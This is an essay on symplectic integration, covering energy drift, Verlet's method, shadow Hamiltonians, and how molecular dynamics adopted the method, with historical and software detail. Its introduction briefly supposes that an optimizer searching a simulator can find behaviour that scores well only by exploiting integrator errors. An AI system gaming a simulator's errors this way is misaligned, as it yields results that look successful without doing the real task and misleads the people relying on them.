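# How molecular dynamics and solar-system simulation adopted symplectic integration, and what it suggests for simulators searched by AI

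## Why simulated energy drifts and what a symplectic method preserves

Computer simulations of atoms and of planets rest on the same calculation. Each body has a position and a velocity, the positions determine the forces, and Newton's second law turns the forces into accelerations. For three or more bodies that attract one another, there is generally no usable formula for their later positions. A program therefore advances them in short time steps, computing the forces, moving every body slightly, and repeating. Simulating a liquid or a protein can take many millions of steps, and simulating the solar system's distant future can take billions. Errors too small to notice in one step can accumulate until a simulated liquid heats up on its own or a planet is in the wrong part of its orbit.

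An integrator is a rule that advances positions and velocities by one time step, an interval of simulated time written h. Molecular dynamics, the simulation of atoms, settled on Verlet's method, and planetary dynamics on the Wisdom–Holman map, which handles the Sun's gravity separately from the planets' pull on one another. Both are symplectic integrators, which reproduce a geometric property of the exact motion and so, under certain conditions, keep the energy error from growing. Their record is also relevant to a more recent use of simulators, in which an optimizer, such as evolution or reinforcement learning, searches for behaviour that scores highly in the simulator. The optimizer may find behaviour that scores well only because of the integrator's errors.

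### Energy as a check on the calculation

Physicists usually describe a moving body by its position q and its momentum p, which is mass times velocity. The Hamiltonian, H, is the total energy written as a function of these two. For a body of mass m with potential energy V(q) it is

H(p, q) = p²/2m + V(q),

and the equations of motion follow from it by differentiation. The position changes at the rate p/m, and the momentum changes at the rate −dV/dq, which is the force. A force of this kind, obtained as the gradient of a potential energy, is conservative: it does no net work around a closed loop. Exact motion under conservative forces leaves H constant, so any change in the computed energy of an isolated system is an error. The kind of change matters, though. A computed energy that wobbles within a fixed band may do little harm over a long run. Energy drift, meaning a systematic rise or fall,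 does more harm the longer the run lasts.

Truncation error comes from replacing continuous motion with finite steps, and round-off error comes from storing numbers with finitely many digits, about 16 in standard double precision. Numerical analysts grade integrators mainly by their order, which is the power of the time step h to which the accumulated truncation error is proportional. Halving h cuts this error to about a quarter for a second-order integrator and about a sixteenth for a fourth-order one.

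An integrator's order describes how its error shrinks as the steps get shorter. It indicates almost nothing about how the error grows as the run gets longer, which is what someone simulating a liquid or a planetary system wants to know. In *Numerical solution of ordinary differential equations*, Hairer and Lubich derive the standard error bound for the simplest integrator. The bound is proportional to h·(e^(LT) − 1), where h is the step size, T is the length of the run, and L measures how sharply the right-hand side of the equations changes with the state. For a fixed T, the bound goes to zero as h does, but for a fixed h, it grows exponentially with T.

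That simplest integrator is the explicit Euler method, which uses the velocity and force at the start of a step for the whole of the step:

qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + h·pₙ/m

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ + h·F(qₙ)

Here n counts the steps and F is the force.

### Verlet's method in three forms

Textbooks and simulation programs write Verlet's method in several ways that look like different algorithms. The oldest-looking form has no velocities in it. It replaces the acceleration a(q), which is force divided by mass, with a difference between three successive positions:

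qₙ₊₁ − 2qₙ + qₙ₋₁ = h²·a(qₙ)

This is the two-step form, since it needs the two latest positions to find the next one. The leapfrog form adds a velocity w that belongs to the middle of each step, with wₙ halfway between steps n and n + 1:

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + h·a(qₙ)

qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + h·wₙ

The third form also keeps a velocity v at the same instants as the positions:

wₙ = vₙ + (h/2)·a(qₙ)

qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + h·wₙ

vₙ₊₁ = wₙ + (h/2)·a(qₙ₊₁)

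Cotter and Reich (2004), in *Time Stepping Algorithms for Classical Molecular Dynamics*, call a velocity update a kick and a position update a drift, which makes the third form kick–drift–kick. (This drift has nothing to do with energy drift.)

The three forms produce the same positions. In the leapfrog form, the second line makes wₙ equal to (qₙ₊₁ − qₙ)/h. Substituting this and the matching expression for wₙ₋₁ into the first line, then multiplying by h, gives the two-step form. In kick–drift–kick, the half-kick that ends one step and the half-kick that begins the next use the same acceleration, because no position changes between them. Merging them into one full kick gives leapfrog. Each form needs only one new force calculation per step, and in large simulations calculating the forces takes nearly all the computing time.

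The choice of form matters only for round-off error. The two-step form loses digits because it adds the very small quantity h²·a to much larger positions. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003), in *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method*, recommend leapfrog because it needs the least computation of the forms and is numerically more stable than the two-step form.

### One oscillator, four integrators

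A mass on a spring is simple enough to work out in full. In units where the mass and angular frequency are both 1, the Hamiltonian is (p² + q²)/2 and the force is −q. The exact motion traces a circle in the (q, p) plane once every 2π units of time, so an integrator with step size h = 0.1 takes about 63 steps per oscillation.

Explicit Euler moves the point along the tangent to its circle, so each step ends outside the circle. The step's length is h times the radius, so by Pythagoras it multiplies the radius by √(1 + h²). After n steps the radius has grown by a factor of (1 + h²)^(n/2), the expression in *Geometric integrators and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method* (2017). Energy is proportional to the square of the radius, so each step multiplies it by 1 + h², or 1.01 when h = 0.1. Over 1,000 steps, or about 16 oscillations, the energy grows roughly 21,000-fold.

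Sampling the force more carefully greatly reduces the energy drift but doesn't eliminate it. Runge's second-order method takes a trial half-step, computes the force there, and uses it for the full step. On the oscillator, it multiplies the energy by 1 + h⁴/4 each step. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method computes the force four times per step and combines the results with weights 1/6, 2/6, 2/6 and 1/6. It multiplies the oscillator's energy by about 1 − h⁶/72 each step, so the oscillator slowly loses energy, by 1.4% in a million steps.

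*The Midpoint Rule as a Variational–Symplectic Integrator. I. Hamiltonian Systems* includes a test on two coupled oscillators in which fourth-order Runge–Kutta also lost energy, at a rate of about 1.1·h⁵ per unit of time. This matches the scaling for the single oscillator, whose loss of h⁶/72 per step amounts to h⁵/72 per unit of time. A non-symplectic integrator can therefore heat or cool a system, and a higher order slows the drift without removing it.

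For Verlet's method, combining the kick, the drift and the second kick into one step from (q, p) to (q′, p′) gives

q′ = (1 − h²/2)·q + h·p

p′ = (1 − h²/2)·p − h·(1 − h²/4)·q

Squaring these and adding them in the right proportion shows that

p′² + (1 − h²/4)·q′² = p² + (1 − h²/4)·q².

The method conserves this quantity exactly, apart from round-off, for any number of steps. The quantity is close to the energy but not equal to it. The exact motion follows a circle, while the computed points stay on an ellipse close to that circle. As they go around the ellipse, the true energy p²/2 + q²/2 rises and falls by 0.25% at h = 0.1, by the same amount in the millionth oscillation as in the first.

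| Integrator (h = 0.1) | Force calculations per step | Energy factor per step | Energy after 1,000 steps | Energy after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1 | 1 + h² | about 21,000 times the start | too large for double precision |
| Runge, second order | 2 | 1 + h⁴/4 | 2.5% too high | about 7 × 10¹⁰ times the start |
| Runge–Kutta, fourth order | 4 | about 1 − h⁶/72 | 0.0014% too low | 1.4% too low |
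| Verlet | 1 | no constant factor | within 0.25% | within 0.25% |

The table makes Verlet's method look better than it is because it leaves out timing errors. The method's points go around the ellipse too fast by a fraction h²/24. After a million steps at h = 0.1, the Verlet oscillator is about 42 radians ahead of the true one, which is more than six whole oscillations, while the fourth-order Runge–Kutta oscillator is only 0.08 radians behind. With the same amount of computation as Runge–Kutta, Verlet's method could take steps a quarter as long, but it would still end up 2.6 radians ahead. Runge–Kutta is therefore the better of the two for finding where the mass is after 16,000 oscillations, but it is a poor choice for finding the energy after a hundred times as many, because by then three-quarters of the energy has gone.

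### Area preservation

These integrators differ most clearly in what they do to a patch of starting points. If every point in a small square in the plane of q and p moves according to the exact equations, the patch travels and, unless the force is that of a perfect spring, also shears and stretches, but its area stays the same. All Hamiltonian motion preserves area in this way, and an integrator that does so too is called symplectic.

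Explicit Euler fails the test. On the oscillator, each step multiplies every area by 1 + h², and the energy grows by the same factor. Fourth-order Runge–Kutta also fails, because each step multiplies both area and energy by about 1 − h⁶/72.

A kick preserves area because it changes p by an amount that depends only on q, so all the points on a given vertical line move up or down together. If we cut the patch into thin vertical strips, a kick slides each strip along its own length without making it longer or wider. A drift does the same with horizontal strips, since it changes q by an amount that depends only on p. Any sequence of kicks and drifts therefore preserves area, and Verlet's method is such a sequence. Explicit Euler uses very similar formulas but updates q and p simultaneously from their old values, so it cannot be split into a kick followed by a drift.

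A system of many bodies has one position–momentum plane for each coordinate. An integrator is symplectic if it preserves the sum of the signed areas that a patch of starting points projects onto these planes. In one dimension, any force that depends only on position gives a kick that preserves area. In more dimensions, the kick is symplectic only if the force is also conservative, meaning that it derives from a potential energy. If it doesn't, the kick still preserves the total volume of a region of starting points, but not the sum of areas.

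Cotter and Reich reach the same result without the geometry. A drift is the exact motion of a system with only kinetic energy, and a kick is the exact motion of one with only potential energy. Exact Hamiltonian motions are symplectic, so a sequence of them is symplectic too.

Area preservation rules out the outward spiral of explicit Euler, because if every starting point of the oscillator spiralled outwards, a disc of starting points would grow into a larger disc. But area preservation alone does not explain why the energy error should stay small in a complicated system with thousands of coordinates.

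### The shadow Hamiltonian

Numerical analysts explain energy drift using backward error analysis. They look for slightly different equations that the computed motion solves, rather than measuring how far it lies from the solution of the original equations. For the oscillator, explicit Euler follows, almost exactly, an oscillator with a little negative friction, which adds energy. Fourth-order Runge–Kutta follows one with a very small amount of ordinary friction. Verlet's method follows a frictionless oscillator with a slightly altered spring.

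Hairer and Lubich describe the general rule: an integrator is symplectic if and only if the altered equations are again Hamiltonian. They then have a conserved energy of their own, the shadow Hamiltonian, which a symplectic integrator conserves almost exactly. For a single coordinate and unit mass, the altered equations in the 2003 survey by Hairer and colleagues lead to

H + h²·[p²·V″(q)/12 − V′(q)²/24] + terms in h⁴ and higher,

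where the primes stand for derivatives of the potential energy. (The survey and Cotter and Reich both print a plus sign before the second term in the bracket. The oscillator shows that it has to be a minus, since only then do the coefficients of q² and p² stand in the ratio 1 − h²/4.) The simulation stays on a surface of constant shadow energy, and the true energy differs from the shadow energy by an amount of order h². The true energy can therefore fluctuate as the bodies move around, but it has nowhere to drift to.

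The method conserves the shadow Hamiltonian only almost exactly because the series that defines it does not usually converge. The theory therefore cuts the series off at some term, which leaves a small drift. Hairer and colleagues prove that for Verlet's method with time step h, the energy error after a time t is at most C·h² + C_N·h^N·t, for times up to h^(−N), where N is any whole number and the constants depend on the system. The first term bounds the fluctuation in energy, and the second bounds the drift. When the forces are analytic, meaning smooth enough for power series to represent them, the result holds for times that grow exponentially as h shrinks.

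Hairer, Lubich and Wanner also prove the same bound using the time symmetry of Verlet's method, which means that reversing all the velocities makes the computed motion retrace its path. So symplecticity is not the only property that could explain the method's good energy behaviour. But time symmetry does not always ensure such behaviour. The second edition of their textbook, *Geometric Numerical Integration* (2006), added examples of symmetric methods whose energy error grows steadily.

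All of this holds only under certain conditions, the first of which is a fixed time step. The shadow Hamiltonian depends on the step size h, so each value of h has a different one. Suppose a program runs the unit oscillator with h = 0.1 whenever the mass moves inwards and h = 0.2 whenever it moves outwards. The energy falls by a factor of 0.9975 on the way in and rises by a factor of 1/0.99 on the way out. It therefore grows by about 0.75% per half-oscillation and more than quadruples over 100 oscillations, even though every step is a valid Verlet step.

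The forces must also be smooth. The correction terms contain higher and higher derivatives of the potential energy, and the constants in the bound depend on the size of those derivatives. If a program switches a force off abruptly at some distance, the derivatives don't exist at that distance and the argument fails.

Finally, the step h must be short compared with the fastest oscillation in the system. For an oscillator of angular frequency ω, Verlet's method conserves the quantity p² + ω²·(1 − h²ω²/4)·q². When hω is below 2, this describes an ellipse, and the computed point cannot leave it. When hω is above 2, the bracket is negative and the curve is a hyperbola, which the point follows to infinity. The energy then grows without bound, even though the method is still symplectic and still conserves its quantity exactly. Stability therefore requires a little over three steps per period of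 the fastest vibration. *Splitting Methods for differential equations* (2024) reports that no other integrator built from kicks and drifts has a better stability limit for the same number of force calculations.

A molecular simulation can be stable even when its time step is too large for the theory to guarantee a small energy drift. According to Hairer and colleagues, molecular simulations routinely run with hω, the step size times the frequency, around 1/2 for their fastest vibrations. At that value, the energy of such a vibration fluctuates by almost 7%, and the theory's "exponentially small" bound on energy drift is no longer small. For this regime, Hairer and colleagues prove a weaker result, which covers time-averaged energies in a model with a single high frequency.

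### A planet on an elongated orbit

Oscillators are unusual in that their period does not depend on their energy, so Hairer and colleagues also compare Verlet's method with Runge's second-order method on the Kepler problem, in which one body orbits a fixed centre of gravity. Their orbit has a period of 2π and an eccentricity of 0.6, which makes the body's greatest distance from the centre four times its smallest. They use time steps of 0.1 and 0.05, or about 63 and 126 steps per orbit.

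Both methods have order 2. Starting from the same state, they give the same position after the first step and stay close together over most of the first orbit. Runge's method has deteriorated badly by 300 steps at h = 0.1 (nearly five orbits) and by 1,200 steps at h = 0.05 (between nine and ten orbits). The Verlet orbit at those points is still an ellipse of about the right size and shape, a difference that the order of the methods does not predict.

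However, the Verlet ellipse slowly turns around the centre, which moves the point of closest approach away from its correct position. In a separate run with h = 0.02 from the same survey, Verlet's method keeps the angular momentum exactly and the energy to within a small error that does not grow, but the vector that gives the direction of the ellipse's long axis drifts steadily. Checking only the energy would not reveal this drift.

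*Examples and Numerical Experiments*, the opening chapter of the textbook, gives the rates at which errors grow on this orbit. With explicit Euler, the energy error grows in proportion to time and the position error in proportion to time squared. An orbit's period depends on its energy, so a steady energy drift makes the body run ahead or behind at an increasing rate. With Verlet's method, the energy error stays bounded and the period is off by a nearly constant amount, so the position error grows only in proportion to time. Over a long enough run, this slower growth improves accuracy more than a good deal of extra precision per step would. *Splitting and composition methods in the numerical integration of differential equations* (2008) reports the same pattern at the same eccentricity, with Verlet's method more accurate than Heun's, another second-order method, for the same amount of computation.

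The slow growth of position error holds only for regular motion. Hairer and colleagues prove it for systems that, like a single planet around the Sun, repeat a fixed set of periodic motions. For Hamiltonian systems in general, they think little can be established over long times beyond the near-conservation of energy. In a liquid, tiny differences between starting positions grow exponentially, so with any integrator the computed positions of the atoms soon bear no relation to the exact ones, even though energy may be well conserved throughout. *Comparison of Very Smooth Cell-Model Trajectories* (2015) followed a single particle with five symplectic and two Runge–Kutta integrators and found that neither good energy conservation nor the ability to run the motion backwards to its start reliably indicated that the computed positions were right.

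## Verlet's method in molecular dynamics, 1964 to the 1990s

Molecular dynamics began without integrators of this kind. In the late 1950s, Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright simulated hard spheres at Livermore in California. Hard spheres move in straight lines until they collide, so the program only had to find the time of the next collision. Real atoms attract and repel one another continuously, so a program has to advance them in short time steps. In 1957, Alder and Wainwright thought this was feasible but would slow the calculation considerably (Battimelli, Ciccotti and Greco, *Computer Meets Theoretical Physics*, 2020).

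### Rahman's liquid argon

Aneesur Rahman, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, published such a simulation in 1964. Berne and Forster (1971), in *Topics in Time-Dependent Statistical Mechanics*, call it the first molecular dynamics study with a "realistic" potential. Rahman followed 864 argon atoms at 94.4 kelvin and a density of 1.374 grams per cubic centimetre. The atoms interacted through the Lennard-Jones potential,

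V(r) = 4ε·[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶],

where r is the distance between two atoms, σ is roughly the diameter of an atom, and ε is the depth of the energy well that holds a pair together. Rahman ignored pairs more than 2.25σ apart. The time step was 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so the 780 steps covered a little under 10⁻¹¹ seconds of the liquid's motion.

Rahman used a predictor–corrector method, which extrapolates the positions, computes the forces there, and then corrects the result. With v for velocity and a for acceleration, the prediction is

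q* = qₙ₋₁ + 2h·vₙ

and, with a* as the acceleration at the predicted position, the correction is

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ + (h/2)·(aₙ + a*)

qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + (h/2)·(vₙ + vₙ₊₁).

The corrected position can then replace q* for another round. Rahman tried one round and two, found two slightly more precise, and used two for the published results. Each round needs new forces, so each step required two force calculations. A cycle of prediction and correction took 45 seconds on Rahman's computer, a CDC 3600, or nearly ten hours for 780 cycles.

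*Discrete Molecular Dynamics* (Toxvaerd, 2023) describes this as a higher-order method, but the formulas above have order 2, the same as Verlet's. They are not symplectic. On the unit oscillator, one round of correction multiplies the energy by about 1 − h⁴/4 each step, and two rounds multiply it by about 1 + h⁶/16, so Rahman's two-round version heats the oscillator very slowly. At h = 0.1, the energy grows by about 0.005% over 780 steps, whereas the one-round version loses about 2%. This h is larger than the equivalent value in Rahman's argon, where the time step times the angular frequency was only about 0.03 for the most common vibrations. A liquid is more complicated than an oscillator, but the temperature in Rahman's simulation also stayed steady for the whole run.

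Rahman judged the simulation mainly by comparing it with real argon. The spacing of the atoms agreed well with X-ray measurements, and the atoms diffused about 15% more slowly than in experiments.

### Verlet's simulation of 1967

Loup Verlet, a theoretical physicist at Orsay, near Paris, had been working on approximate theories of liquids when Rahman's paper caught his interest. He spent a year in New York from 1965 at the invitation of the physicist Joel Lebowitz, and there he had access to a powerful new computer at the Courant Institute. In 1967 he published the resulting simulations of a Lennard-Jones fluid of about a thousand particles, from which he calculated thermodynamic properties that Rahman had not covered.

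Verlet's time step was also about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. *Discrete Molecular Dynamics* puts this at around a hundred steps per typical vibration. At that rate, the oscillator's energy would fluctuate by about 0.1%. At first, then, the new integrator reduced the computation per step without lengthening the step. It needed one force calculation per step, where Rahman had used two.

The same paper introduced a second way to save computing time, which probably saved more. A thousand particles form about half a million pairs, and most of these are too far apart to interact. Verlet had the program keep a list of each particle's neighbours and compute forces only for pairs on the list. According to Battimelli and colleagues, this made the force calculation 4 to 20 times faster. The first change, computing forces once per step instead of twice, could at best halve the time. *From fifty years ago, the birth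 of modern liquid-state science* (2016) describes both the integrator and the neighbour list as improvements to the efficiency of Rahman's approach.

Verlet gave no reasons for the integrator in 1967. Toxvaerd, who learned of it from a conference talk by Lebowitz in Copenhagen in 1966, notes that the paper introduced the formula "without any explanation". Toxvaerd's supervisor had been a postdoctoral researcher at Lebowitz's university at the time, and reported that the derivation came from Taylor series:

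q(t + h) = q(t) + h·v(t) + (h²/2)·a(t) + (h³/6)·b(t) + terms in h⁴

q(t − h) = q(t) − h·v(t) + (h²/2)·a(t) − (h³/6)·b(t) + terms in h⁴

Here b is the rate at which the acceleration changes. When we add the two lines, the terms in h and h³ cancel, which leaves the two-step form of Verlet's method with an error of order h⁴ in each step. The method still has order 2 overall, because an error in one step also changes the velocity implied by the next pair of positions, which keeps adding to the error in position. This derivation doesn't involve areas, energy or long runs, so it only gives a reason to expect good accuracy for one force calculation per step.

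Verlet explained the choice forty years later, in a 2007 book that Battimelli and colleagues quote. He described the algorithm as one "among other procedures to speed up the calculations" and called it "Simple, stable, and accurate". This is the most direct evidence of his motive, but it is a recollection written long after mathematicians had explained why the method is stable.

### Earlier discoveries and later variants

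Verlet later became interested in the history of science and found the method in several older works. Hairer and colleagues mention Jean-Baptiste Delambre's 1792 calculations of logarithms and astronomical tables. In 1907, the Norwegian physicist Carl Störmer used higher-order versions to compute the paths of the charged particles that cause the aurora as they move through the Earth's magnetic field. In 1909, Philip Cowell and Andrew Crommelin used the method to compute the orbit of Halley's Comet.

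The oldest known use of the method is in Isaac Newton's *Principia* of 1687. Newton wanted to prove that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Suppose a body moves in a straight line from A to B in one interval. Without a force, it would travel the same distance again in the next interval, to a point c. Newton instead gives it an impulse at B towards the Sun at S, so that it arrives at C, where the line cC is parallel to BS. Triangles SAB and SBc have equal bases and the same height, so their areas are equal. Triangles SBc and SBC share the side SB, and their third corners lie on a line parallel to it, so their areas are equal too. The body therefore sweeps out the same area in every interval, however long the intervals are. Newton then lets the intervals shrink to zero, which turns the chain of straight lines into a smooth orbit.

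Each of Newton's intervals is a drift, and each impulse is a kick. His proof shows that Verlet's method conserves angular momentum exactly around a fixed centre, which explains why it did so in the Kepler test described above. But Newton was proving a theorem about continuous motion and didn't propose the construction as a way to compute orbits. Toxvaerd (2024) nevertheless argues in *Newton's algorithm for discrete classical dynamics* that the algorithm is Newton's, and adds that Verlet learned of the passage only shortly before he died in 2019. Levesque and Hansen also trace the method back to Newton in *The origin of computational Statistical Mechanics in France*.

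The two-step form cannot start from a single set of positions and velocities, and it gives each velocity only after the program has computed the next position. Leapfrog gives velocities at mid-step, which makes it awkward to find the kinetic and potential energy at the same moment. The velocity form, or kick–drift–kick version, avoids these problems. William Swope and colleagues published it in 1982 in a study of small clusters of water molecules. Verlet returned to the subject in 1993 with a version in integer arithmetic.

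The many names for these forms still cause confusion. In 2024 two researchers argued in the *Journal of Chemical Physics* that velocity Verlet differs from position Verlet, which begins and ends each step with half a drift. Toxvaerd replied that position Verlet is the same method shifted in time by half a step. Both sides have a point. If a velocity Verlet program and a position Verlet program start from identical positions and velocities, they calculate their first forces at different positions and so follow slightly different paths. But either program could have produced the other's path from a suitable starting point.

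### Gear's methods, the main rival

The main competitors to Verlet's method were the predictor–corrector methods named after the numerical analyst C. William Gear, which gain accuracy by storing more information about the motion. The four-value version stores each coordinate's position q, velocity v, acceleration a and the acceleration's rate of change b. At each time step, of length h, the program extrapolates all four with a Taylor series and calculates the force at the extrapolated position. This force gives a new acceleration, which usually differs a little from the extrapolated one. The program then corrects the Taylor-series terms q, h·v, (h²/2)·a and (h³/6)·b by adding 1/6, 5/6, 1 and 1/3, respectively, of the difference in (h²/2)·a.

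There are versions with five, six or more values, which allow higher orders. There is also a three-value version, with the fractions 0, 1 and 1, and the textbook account in *Molecular dynamics* points out that this is just velocity Verlet. Formally, then, Verlet's method is the simplest of the Gear methods. The larger ones also have a connection with Störmer. If we eliminate the stored derivatives from the four-value version, its extrapolated positions satisfy

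qₙ₊₁ − 2qₙ + qₙ₋₁ = (h²/12)·(14aₙ − 5aₙ₋₁ + 4aₙ₋₂ − aₙ₋₃),

which is one of the higher-order formulas that numerical analysts name after Störmer. It has the same left-hand side as Verlet's method but uses three earlier accelerations as well as the latest one.

A Gear method of this kind needs one force calculation per step, as Verlet's does, so the two take about the same computation for a given step size. On the unit oscillator, the four-value Gear method multiplies the energy by about 1 − h⁶/12 each step. With h = 0.1, it is clearly better than Verlet's method, losing only 0.008% of the energy in 1,000 steps, whereas the energy with Verlet's method fluctuates by 0.25%. With h = 0.5, it is useless because it loses about 70% of the energy in 1,000 steps, while the energy with Verlet's method stays within about 7%.

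Herman Berendsen and Wilfred van Gunsteren found a similar pattern in 1986, when they tested how well each method conserved energy on a protein at different time steps. The Gear methods did better at short steps, but Verlet's method was considerably more stable at long ones. *Verlet Integration*, a set of lecture notes that reports the comparison, adds that higher orders improved efficiency only marginally and that results worsened beyond the seventh order.

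Which method was preferable therefore depended on how much error a chemist could accept. Berendsen and van Gunsteren thought a good deal was acceptable, because statistical averages were what mattered. "The purpose is never to produce reliable trajectories," they wrote. They had the impression that energy noise as large as 10% of the normal fluctuation in kinetic energy was still acceptable, and at that level they always preferred Verlet's method or leapfrog. In a liquid of 864 atoms, the kinetic energy fluctuates by at most about 3%, so this would allow noise of up to roughly 0.3% of the kinetic energy. Their threshold was a judgement based on experience, and they acknowledged that very few people had systematically evaluated integrators by the quality of the averages. If a study needed much smaller errors, a different method could be preferable.

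The lecture notes give another reason for accepting a less accurate integrator. The forces are not very realistic, so a chemist gains little from solving slightly wrong equations very precisely. The notes make an exception for the solar system, where astronomers know the law of gravity well.

### What simulation packages looked for

By the mid-1990s, many chemists were using commercial programs and did not write integrators themselves. One such program was Discover, from the company Biosym. Its manual, in the chapter *Molecular Dynamics*, gives four criteria for a good integrator:

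- It should be fast, ideally with one energy evaluation per time step. (The program obtains the forces from the same evaluation.)
- It should need little computer memory.
- It should allow a relatively long time step.
- It should conserve energy well.

Discover 2.9.5 used leapfrog. Discover 95.0 offered three integrators, with velocity Verlet as the default because Biosym thought it met the criteria best. The second, a fourth-order predictor–corrector method called Adams–Bashforth–Moulton, required two energy evaluations per step. It also had to store results from the three previous steps, and it needed another integrator to produce the first three. The third, fourth-order Runge–Kutta, required four evaluations per step and, in Biosym's own tests, very small time steps. Biosym praised it for handling almost any kind of equation but recommended against using it often.

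Three of these criteria are about cost. The fourth is about energy, but Biosym treated energy conservation as something to observe in practice, and symplecticity is not on the list at all. Some later teaching material does include it. *Basic MD*, a university course text, asks for no systematic energy drift and adds that an integrator should preferably be reversible in time and symplectic. (It defines symplectic as preserving volume in the space of positions and momenta, which is a weaker property.)

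### Did false heating drive the change?

The dates rule out most of the explanation that physics led molecular dynamics to adopt symplectic integration. In that explanation, early simulations heated up on their own, researchers realised that their integrators violated the geometry of Hamiltonian motion, and they switched to a symplectic one.

In 1956, eleven years before Verlet's paper, René De Vogelaere proved that the scheme is symplectic. Hairer and colleagues describe his paper as short, clear and elegant. He submitted it to a journal, but it was never published. It was addressed to physicists at laboratories such as Brookhaven and CERN, and it contained no worked example. Nobody followed it up until Ronald Ruth did in 1983 and Feng Kang in 1985. Three papers of 1988, by Lasagni, Sanz-Serna and Suris, then led to a rapid increase in work on symplectic integrators, and the first book on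 the subject came out in 1994. By the time of Ruth's paper, Verlet's method had been in use for sixteen years, and Swope and colleagues had already published the velocity form. Unless Verlet knew of De Vogelaere's manuscript, and there is no evidence that he did, the theory cannot have been why molecular dynamics took up the method.

There is little sign that false heating was a concern in the 1960s, although researchers could have seen a temperature rising without having a theory to explain it. Rahman's run was steady, and Battimelli and colleagues' account of Verlet's year in New York describes the new algorithm as stable and reliable but doesn't mention a simulation that had gone wrong. In their 1971 review, Berne and Forster told readers to monitor the total energy and treated any variation in it as inaccuracy in the solution, but they read a steady drift in the average kinetic energy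 as a sign that the system had not reached equilibrium. They also warned that many of the studies they reviewed did not report how well energy was conserved, so readers could not always judge how far to trust them. If energy drift had been the field's main worry, more authors would presumably have reported it.

The early runs were also too short for slow drift to do much damage. Van Gunsteren and Berendsen's *Computer Simulation of Molecular Dynamics* (1990) gives the length of Rahman's simulation as about 10 picoseconds, or around a thousand steps. By 1990 typical runs lasted 100 to 1,000 picoseconds, or up to a million steps of one femtosecond. At h = 0.1, the oscillator integrated with the four-value Gear method loses less than a hundredth of a percent of its energy in a thousand steps, but about 8% in a million. Drift would therefore have been a much better reason to choose Verlet's method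 in 1990 than in 1967, and the 1986 protein comparison suggests that some specialists were by then choosing it partly for that reason.

The evidence suggests that Verlet's method was first adopted because it was fast and simple. Verlet described it as a way to speed up calculations, and the 2016 history presents it as a gain in efficiency. It needed half as many force calculations as Rahman's two-round scheme, and a program for it is only a few lines long. Its observed stability probably helped, since Verlet mentioned it and later users confirmed it, but nearly all the testimony about stability dates from the 1980s or later. It is harder to say why the many other researchers took up the method because, as *Discrete Molecular Dynamics* points out, most articles that report molecular simulations do not mention which integrator they used.

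## Energy errors that Verlet integration did not remove

The bound on energy error for Verlet's method assumes smooth forces, which most molecular simulations do not have. To save time, programs cut forces off at some distance, miss a few pairs of atoms, and recompute slow forces less often than fast ones. Most also add a thermostat, a rule that adjusts velocities to hold the temperature steady. Some of these changes make the energy drift, and others distort the simulated material while the energy or temperature looks normal.

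### Cutting off the forces

Most programs, like Rahman's, ignore pairs of atoms beyond a cutoff distance, traditionally 2.5σ for Lennard-Jones atoms. If the potential is cut off there without adjustment, the energy jumps whenever a pair crosses the cutoff. The usual remedy is to subtract a constant so that the potential reaches zero at the cutoff. The force still jumps, because it is the slope of the potential, which subtracting a constant doesn't change.

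In *Energy conservation in molecular dynamics simulations of classical systems*, Toxvaerd, Heilmann and Dyre (2012) measured the effect in a liquid of 2,000 Lennard-Jones particles. Their time step was h = 0.005 in the potential's natural unit of time, or about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds for argon, close to what Rahman and Verlet had used. In runs of 10,000 steps, the energy per particle fluctuated with a standard deviation of 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ (in units of ε) whether or not the force was continuous at the cutoff. With a continuous force, adding the first correction term of the shadow Hamiltonian reduced this to 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. About 99% of the fluctuation therefore came from monitoring an energy function that the method does not quite conserve.

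Over 100 million steps, the cutoff did matter. To exaggerate its effect, Toxvaerd and colleagues moved it in to 1.5σ, which made the discontinuity 20 times larger. They then smoothed the potential by multiplying it by

(r_c − r)ⁿ / [(r_c − r)ⁿ + αⁿ],

where r_c is the cutoff distance and α = 0.1. This makes the first n derivatives continuous at the cutoff. Without smoothing, the energy drifted. With n = 2 it drifted far less, and with n = 4 they could see no drift in 100 million steps, which is about a microsecond of argon's motion. This agrees with a proof by Hairer that the corrected energy stays constant to fourth order in h if enough derivatives are continuous.

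With 16-digit arithmetic, round-off error in the same runs disturbed the particles' paths but not the energy. When Toxvaerd and colleagues reversed all the velocities, the particles failed to retrace their paths after about 1,500 steps, because tiny errors grow exponentially in a liquid. Round-off changes the energy only by small random amounts that mostly cancel. In single precision, which has about seven digits, the energy drifted upwards even with the smoothest potential.

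In everyday work, cutoff drift is often too small to notice. By default, GROMACS, a widely used simulation program, shifts the potential so that it is zero at the cutoff but leaves the jump in the force. The chapter *Molecular Dynamics* in its manual says that the resulting drift is extremely small and that other errors, such as those from holding bonds rigid, may be larger.

### Pairs missing from the neighbour list

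Verlet's neighbour list adds another error because programs rebuild it only every so often. Between rebuilds, two atoms that were too far apart to be listed can come within the cutoff, and the program leaves out the force between them until the next rebuild. GROMACS reduces this error by also listing pairs slightly beyond the cutoff, within an extra distance called the buffer.

When a simulation has a thermostat, the user can set a tolerance for energy drift and GROMACS will choose the buffer. The program assumes that atoms fly freely between rebuilds, so that over a time t the distance between two atoms of masses m₁ and m₂ changes by a random amount with variance t²·k_B·T·(1/m₁ + 1/m₂), where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. From this and the shape of the potential near the cutoff, it estimates the energy error from missing pairs, then adjusts the buffer until the estimate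 meets the tolerance. According to the manual, the default tolerance is 0.005 kilojoules per mole per nanosecond for each particle. Actual drift is usually about a tenth of the tolerance, partly because atoms in a liquid collide.

Energy drift can be small even when the pair list is incomplete. In the GROMACS manual's test on water, the drift was small with no buffer because the errors from missing hydrogen–hydrogen pairs and missing oxygen–hydrogen pairs had opposite signs and cancelled. GROMACS does not rely on such cancellation when it sets the buffer.

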